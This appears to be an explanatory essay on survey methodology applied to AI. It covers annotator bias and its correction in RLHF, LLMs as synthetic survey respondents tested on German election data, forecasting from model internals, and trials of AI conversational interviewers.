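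The researchers tested PAIR in a simulation based on the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment. They created the two types by making A annotators less likely and B annotators more likely to call a tweet offensive, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Then they trained RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, on balanced, unbalanced and corrected labels. Models trained on unbalanced labels predicted the share of annotators who would find a tweet offensive less accurately, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. With the corrected labels, the models did about as well as with balanced ones. But PAIR barely changed how well the models sorted tweets into offensive and not offensive, because the unbalanced labels had hardly worsened the sorting. For hate speech, which was much rarer, PAIR brought no clear gain except on tweets the annotators disagreed on.

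The researchers knew each simulated annotator's type because they had created the types. With real annotators, someone has to work out which characteristics affect the labels, find population figures for them and trust people to describe themselves truthfully. Copying also adds no new opinions, and if the three B annotators happen to be unusual, it doubles the weight of their views.

Weighting doesn't reveal whether a disagreement is a mistake or a difference of opinion. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, try to separate the two with a model adapted from psychological testing and survey research. If an item has one correct label, the tendency of annotator *i* to label item *j* correctly on occasion *t* is

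Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true label and βⱼ is the item's difficulty. The term ρᵢ covers the annotator's lasting habits, such as carelessness or a lack of expertise, and σᵢⱼₜ covers passing influences such as tiredness. For matters of opinion, the researchers replace μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is how far this annotator's settled view of the item differs from the shared one. The right response depends on which term is large. Clearer items and instructions reduce β, and training or rest may reduce ρ and σ, but δ is information that a majority vote would discard.

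They applied the model to a dataset in which four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and the reasons for them, without knowing whose they were. When the researchers treated the consensus as the truth, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, although the researchers had identified ambiguity from the labels themselves. When they instead treated each annotator's own later judgement as the truth, errors depended mostly on the annotator and hardly on the item.

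Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths fit this task better than a single one. The evidence is thin. It comes from only four annotators, and when they reviewed one another's labels, the variance due to the item (0.94) was nearly as large as the variance due to the reviewer's strictness (1.16) and much larger than the variance due to particular pairs of annotators agreeing or disagreeing (0.23). The pair variance is the part that most resembles a real difference in interpretation. The annotators probably found some items confusing and held different views on others.

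### Feedback as survey and as content moderation

Companies also tell RLHF annotators in advance what a good answer is, a problem that better weighting can't solve. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, a paper for the fairness conference FAccT, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is both a survey, because it collects, filters and combines human judgements, and a form of content moderation, because it determines which outputs a model may produce. They focus on how companies choose and instruct annotators.

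D'Alonzo and colleagues find that RLHF falls well short of accepted standards for surveys. Pollsters have to define the population they are describing, check that a question measures what they want to know, and explain how they combined the answers. RLHF is also hard to scrutinise as content moderation. When a social network removes a post under its rules, users can often see that it has gone. But once a rule has shaped a model's training, outsiders can't easily tell the company's instructions from the annotators' own preferences. They base their case on a critical reading of OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017. This is good evidence of how little OpenAI discloses, but weaker evidence of what it does internally or of what other companies do.

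A survey researcher wants annotators to give their own views, while a moderator wants them to apply the rules. If the rules settle most comparisons, a representative pool of annotators changes little, PAIR has little to correct, and the people who write the rules make the important choices. Either way, outsiders need to see the instructions, the question wording and some information about the annotators, which Eckman and colleagues had already asked developers to publish. AAPOR has run a similar disclosure scheme for pollsters since 2014. The scheme's members have produced better polls than other firms, though careful pollsters may be more willing to join.

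### What models should be aligned to

Developers also have to decide what to measure. Kreuter (2025) began *Adaptive Alignment*, an invited talk at ICML, by asking what AI systems should be aligned to. She wants developers to learn from how societies have measured public preferences and moral norms, and to avoid well-known mistakes such as unrepresentative samples and wording that influences the answer. Because norms change, she also wants them to keep measuring and updating their systems, in lasting collaboration with social scientists. For example, a developer might ask a new sample the same questions every year and adjust the reward model when the answers change.

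Much of the material already exists. In AAPOR's *2025 Presidential Address* (2025), Kreuter pointed to ICPSR, a social science archive with roughly 7 million variables from more than 21,000 studies. She proposed turning it into structured training data, from which models could learn how values and opinions differ between groups and change over time. She also proposed using surveys as benchmarks, so that developers would test LLMs on questions about society as well as on bar exams and maths problems. She cited Folktables, a popular machine-learning benchmark built from the American Community Survey, as a precedent.

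These proposals need more work. Folktables covers facts such as income, and values are harder to score. Developers who train a model on the archive can't fairly test it on the same answers, so they would have to hold some surveys back. Training on survey data would also improve a model's knowledge of what people think, but whether it behaves as they would like would still depend heavily on what developers reward.

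A more basic objection is that an accurate measure of public opinion can be a poor guide to right and wrong. Surveys from decades ago record views about women and gay people that few developers would want a model to adopt, and norms can also change for the worse. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, the slides of an AAPOR course, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) give the example of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority may rate as safe. Making the annotators representative would not help, because the majority would still outvote the people whom the tweets harm. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter accept that expertise matters more than representativeness for niche tasks, and they recommend treating disagreement as information. That keeps minority views in the data, but a developer still has to decide which view to follow when a chatbot has to give one answer. No survey can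 settle that, although a good one can show how many people would disagree with a choice, and who they are.

Human labels also matter less than they did. Developers now often have a model compare answers, or reward answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. In 2024 Eckman and colleagues argued that models trained on human data can show many of the same response biases, that models trained on other models' labels can behave oddly, and that people would still have to do the most important labelling. In course slides from 2026, Eckman and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that LLMs match people on narrow, structured tasks and sometimes beat crowdworkers, but can fail on subjective tasks, and that developers who remove people altogether have no independent check on the results.

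The objection holds where a program can check the answer, and survey methods have little to add there. It is weaker against AI feedback, because somebody still writes the question that the AI judge answers. The prompts in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tell a model that it is an expert rater and ask it to pick the better of two summaries, much as a company would instruct a person. Somebody also has to decide what "better" means. UltraFeedback is a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers. *Helpful or Safe?* reports that two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's preferences 73% and 75% of the time, but a scorer trained for safety agreed only 45% of the time. Replacing human annotators with GPT-4 had not made the labels neutral between helpfulness and safety.

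## Language models as survey respondents and interviewers

Some researchers also want to replace survey respondents with synthetic ones, which are LLMs prompted to answer questions as a person with given characteristics would. Response rates are falling and costs are rising, as The Conversation's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* points out, while an LLM costs little and nearly always answers. Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *More Parameters Than Populations*, reviewed 189 papers on LLMs in survey research and found that synthetic respondents were one of three main uses, along with developing questionnaires and classifying text. Kreuter and her colleagues have tested synthetic respondents on German and international election data. They have also tried using LLMs to interview real people, which few others had studied.

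### How to make a synthetic respondent

1. Take a real person's record from a survey and pick out some characteristics, such as age, gender, education, region and preferred party.
2. Write them into a short description, called a persona, and tell the model to answer as that person would.
3. Add the survey question and the date of the survey.
4. Read the answer. Researchers can let the model write freely and sort the text into categories, or look at the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens (words or parts of words), such as the names of the parties.
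5. Repeat this for every record, add up the answers, and compare the totals with those of the real respondents, overall and within groups.

Many early studies simplified the fourth step by using only the probabilities for the first token. *My Answer is C*, a 2024 paper by Xinpeng Wang, Kreuter and others, reported that these probabilities did not match the answers that chat models then wrote.

For the last step, a common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the real distribution of answers *P* and the synthetic one *Q*:

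distance = √(½ *D*(*P*, *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*, *M*))

Here *M* is the average of the two distributions, and *D*(*P*, *M*) is the sum of *p* × log₂(*p*/*m*) over all answers. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If real people split evenly between "the economy" and "something else", but 80% of synthetic respondents choose the economy, the distance is 0.27.

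### A test on German voters

Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, used a panel survey from the German Longitudinal Election Study in which people name, in their own words, the most important problem facing Germany. The researchers, including Kreuter, gave each persona six characteristics and asked three open models, Llama 2, Gemma and Mixtral, the question in German. They labelled 1,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted all the answers into 16 categories.

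For November 2019, the distance between the simulated and real answers was 0.28 for Llama 2, 0.29 for Mixtral and 0.62 for Gemma. About 42% of Gemma's answers were about COVID-19, which was not yet a political issue. The team then ran Llama 2 on ten waves of the panel, up to 2021, and the distance stayed between 0.20 and 0.30. Llama 2's answers shifted with the news, but too strongly. In spring 2020, 92% of them named health policy, while the real answers were far more varied.

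Ma and colleagues write that the model represents the population less well when opinions are more diverse. However, they report a correlation of −0.35 between diversity and distance, which suggests a closer match when opinions are more diverse, and ten waves are too few to settle the question. Their finding on parties is more convincing because others have found something similar. Given how uniform each group's answers were, Llama 2 matched supporters of the Greens and the Left better than expected, and supporters of the far-right AfD worse. In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, Leah von der Heyde, Anna-Carolina Haensch and Alexander Wenz had found that GPT-3.5's predictions of the 2017 German vote were also biased towards the Greens and the Left.

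One experiment varied which characteristics the persona included. The table shows how strongly each characteristic was associated with the answers, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| Characteristic | Real respondents | Llama 2, given only this | Llama 2, given all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Party | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| School education | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
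| Gender | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Vocational qualification | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

When the prompt included only where people lived, the model treated region as about seven times as important as it really was, a fairly literal form of stereotyping. Including all six characteristics mostly corrected this and reduced the distance by 0.15 compared with a prompt that included none. Party preference helped most, but it is also one of the things a pollster is least likely to know about someone who refused to take part.

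### Forecasting from internal states

The models may hold better information than their answers show. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, including Kreuter, tested this in *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026). They ignored the answers and measured what happens inside the model, a method they call mechanistic forecasting.

An LLM processes a prompt in layers. Part of each layer adds a sum of fixed vectors to the model's running representation of the text:

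update = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + …

The vectors *v* are the same for every prompt, and some of them make a particular party's name more likely to come next. The numbers *m* depend on the prompt and determine how much each vector counts. The method uses the vectors and numbers in four steps.

1. Feed the model parties' positions from voting-advice tools, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise each party from the model's internal state.
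2. Find the vectors that point most clearly in the probe's direction or directly away from it. Keep those that lower the probability of the party's name when their contribution is reversed.
3. Give the model the personas, each in ten different wordings, and record the values of *m*.
4. Average these values, weighting each by how closely its vector aligns with the probe. This gives each persona a score for each party, and the researchers combine the scores into group-level estimates.

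They tested this method on seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and on surveys from six national elections, and checked whether it matched the survey data more closely than the models' output probabilities did. It did so most consistently for age, education and employment in the United States and Britain. It did less well on demographic characteristics in New Zealand, political orientation in the Netherlands and attitudes to immigration in Germany. In most countries it outperformed the output probabilities more often with chat models than with the same models before chat training, so chat training may push the output away from what real voters say. Putting the parties' positions in the prompt instead often worked less well.

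A forecaster needs to know beforehand which method to trust. Ball and colleagues suggest using the internal states when the output probabilities are spread almost evenly over the categories, and in those cases the typical error generally fell. But they estimated the relationship behind this rule only from cases in which the internal states had already proved more accurate, so it needs a test on new elections. All six elections were over before the study, and four took place before any of the models existed, so the method has so far recovered known voting patterns, which is easier than forecasting. Using the internal states also requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give, and a survey to set the mix of personas. Ball and colleagues present the method as a complement to surveys, not a substitute.

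### Letting the model write freely

Most simulations still make the model choose from a list of answers. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues, including Kreuter (2025), reviewed 53 simulation studies and found that only 11 included any free text and only four relied mainly on it. They argue for open answers because a list steers people towards the researcher's categories and hides views that nobody thought to include, both familiar problems in surveys. A written answer also gives reasons, so a researcher can check whether they fit the persona the model was given.

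This is a position paper without an experiment, and the German study gives a reason for caution. Real respondents named the country's main problem in 2.3 words on average, while the models used 26 to 44, even though the prompt asked for one concise sentence. A fluent explanation can make a persona seem more human without making it more accurate. Open answers are probably most useful for testing a questionnaire, where an unexpected reading of a question is helpful even if no real voter shares it.

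### Why synthetic answers do not remove nonresponse bias

In her 2025 presidential address to AAPOR, Kreuter said that AI could eliminate nonresponse because researchers can generate as many personas as they like. She then asked whether it would solve nonresponse bias and answered, "So far, the answer is a clear no."

The tram poll shows why these are different questions. Suppose again that the younger people who answered were unusually keen, with 70% in favour when the true figure for their age group was 60%. A model learns from the 400 answers and predicts the answers of the 600 missing people from their age. The poll now has 350 supporters among 500 younger people and 200 among 500 older ones. That puts support at 55%, the same as after weighting, when the true figure is 50%. The result is arguably worse than the weighted poll, because a reader who sees 1,000 answers will trust it more.

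To do better, the model would need information on how people who refuse differ from people of the same age who answer. It may have learned some of this from other text, since people who avoid pollsters do write online, but the poll can't be used to check whether it has. In slides on LLMs and surveys, Kreuter (2024) called filling in missing answers promising but wanted comparisons with other methods. She also noted that missing data are easier to handle when they are missing at random or for a known reason.

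*Successfully Navigating the Disruption AI will Bring to Survey Research* (Rothschild, Buskirk and colleagues, 2025), which Kreuter also co-authored, compares this use of AI with other uses.

| Role of the AI | Opportunity | Risk | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Drafts, tests and translates questions | Gives non-experts false confidence | High potential, manageable risk |
| Interviewer | Keeps people engaged and draws out richer answers | Asks leading or improper questions with nobody watching; exposes private data | High potential, high risk |
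| Respondent | Stands in for people who are hard to reach | Repeats biases in its training data and gives a false sense of coverage | Limited impact, high risk |

They add that companies train chatbots to be pleasant, which may make synthetic respondents too agreeable and too reluctant to give socially unacceptable answers. They also suspect that LLMs have read many write-ups of surveys but few individual responses. They base this on what ChatGPT told them about its own training, which is weak evidence. Their economic argument is better. Online panels have already made real respondents cheap, so synthetic ones would save less money.

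Synthetic respondents may also enter a survey uninvited. *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports that online surveys that anyone can join are increasingly vulnerable to bogus, AI-driven respondents seeking the reward. Pew avoids much of this risk by drawing households at random from address lists.

### What fine-tuning could change

There is a good case for using synthetic respondents in a narrower role, where a survey with a good sample asks each person fewer questions and a model estimates the remaining answers. Rothschild and colleagues accept that LLMs have had some success in predicting how new combinations of people would answer a familiar question, and how people would answer a question similar to one they had already answered. Statisticians have long used regression models for the first task. An LLM also processes the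 wording of questions, so it can attempt to predict answers to new ones.

Fine-tuning, or further training on survey data, looks like the most promising way to do this. Kreuter's 2024 slides describe work by Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee, who fine-tuned models on 33 rounds of the US General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021. In 2025 Tobias Holtdirk and colleagues applied fine-tuning directly to systematic nonresponse in German voting data. Fine-tuning can plausibly correct a model's political slant. But the model learns from people who answered, so in the tram poll it would learn that 70% of younger people want the tram. Like weighting, fine-tuning can remove nonresponse bias if the recorded characteristics explain who refuses. Otherwise the model needs useful information from elsewhere.

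Evidence from 2026 doesn't overturn Kreuter's answer. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 questions based on the World Values Survey to four small models and treated repeated conversations as separate respondents. With one setup, a Mistral model's average answers were about as close to American ones as those of another Western country. But the links between its answers, such as between views on religion and views on working mothers, differed from the American pattern much more than any two of the countries studied differed from each other, so such data would badly mislead anyone studying which opinions go together. Small technical choices also mattered. The model's error rose from 0.022 to 0.188 when it always picked the most likely next token instead of drawing at random. Libovický also cites a finding that training on the World Values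 Survey can make a model's portrayals of different cultures more alike.

That study used no personas, and all of these tests used models far weaker than the best current ones. A stronger model may well predict the average respondent better. But the German and six-country studies compared their models with people who had taken part in a survey. A direct test of nonresponse bias needs the true answers of people who refused, which could come from records like the employment data Kreuter and Trappmann once used to check a panel survey. Until a model passes such a test, "so far" and "no" both still seem right.

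### Models that interview real people

Language models can also interview people. This is appealing because long, open conversations reveal more than tick-box surveys, but trained interviewers are too expensive to hold thousands of them. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024), which Kreuter co-authored, describes a first trial in a university seminar. GPT-4 conducted five interviews about politics and students conducted six, using the same questionnaire.

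The AI and the student interviewers both broke the interviewing guidelines often, with 72 violations per AI interview and 64 per human one. The students committed 94% of the failures to restate an answer and check that they had understood it, while the AI committed 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear answer. Respondents gave the AI longer answers (52 words compared with 33), and coders found the two sets of answers about equally relevant, but respondents found the AI interview less interesting. The students had only ten minutes of instruction, which makes them an easy standard to meet, and eleven interviews can show only that the method works at all.

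Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger follow-up in a second paper called *AI Conversational Interviewing*. They randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration with an AI by voice, by typed chat, or by whichever they preferred. Participants then took an ordinary survey on the same subject. Those who finished rated the AI as polite, clear and impartial, and most felt the conversation captured their views better than the survey did. They produced about 609 words each by voice and 300 in chat, where answers grew shorter after about ten turns.

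The conversations also showed differences that did not appear in the survey scores. Supporters of the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP gave fairly similar ratings on an 11-point immigration scale, but social cohesion made up 19% of what Social Democratic supporters talked about, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. Wuttke and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not an estimate for all German voters.

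The final analysis includes only 571 of the 1,039 participants. The researchers had asked people to type in an ID number by hand, and they lost about a quarter because they could not match interviews to surveys. Others gave up, especially those who had to use voice. The favourable ratings therefore come from people who finished, and those who disliked the interview most had probably left, which is a form of nonresponse bias. Even among those who finished, many would choose the ordinary survey next time, particularly after typing their answers. An AI interviewer may get more information from each participant, but people can refuse it as easily as they can refuse a human interviewer.

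The profession's position is close to Kreuter's, although she did not write it. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) report for an AAPOR task force that synthetic answers pose particularly serious risks outside clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. They see potential in AI interviewers but worry about neutrality, consent and whether everyone gets a comparable interview. They also warn researchers not to assume that a tool will keep working the same way. Wuttke and colleagues had already run into this problem when they tried GPT-5 with prompts written for GPT-4o. The newer model asked too many follow-up questions and lost track of the conversation, so they went back to GPT-4o.

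The task force wants researchers to disclose, for every study, what they used AI for, how people checked the results, and how many human respondents there were. Under that rule, the pollster who filled in the tram survey would have to report 400 respondents, not 1,000.
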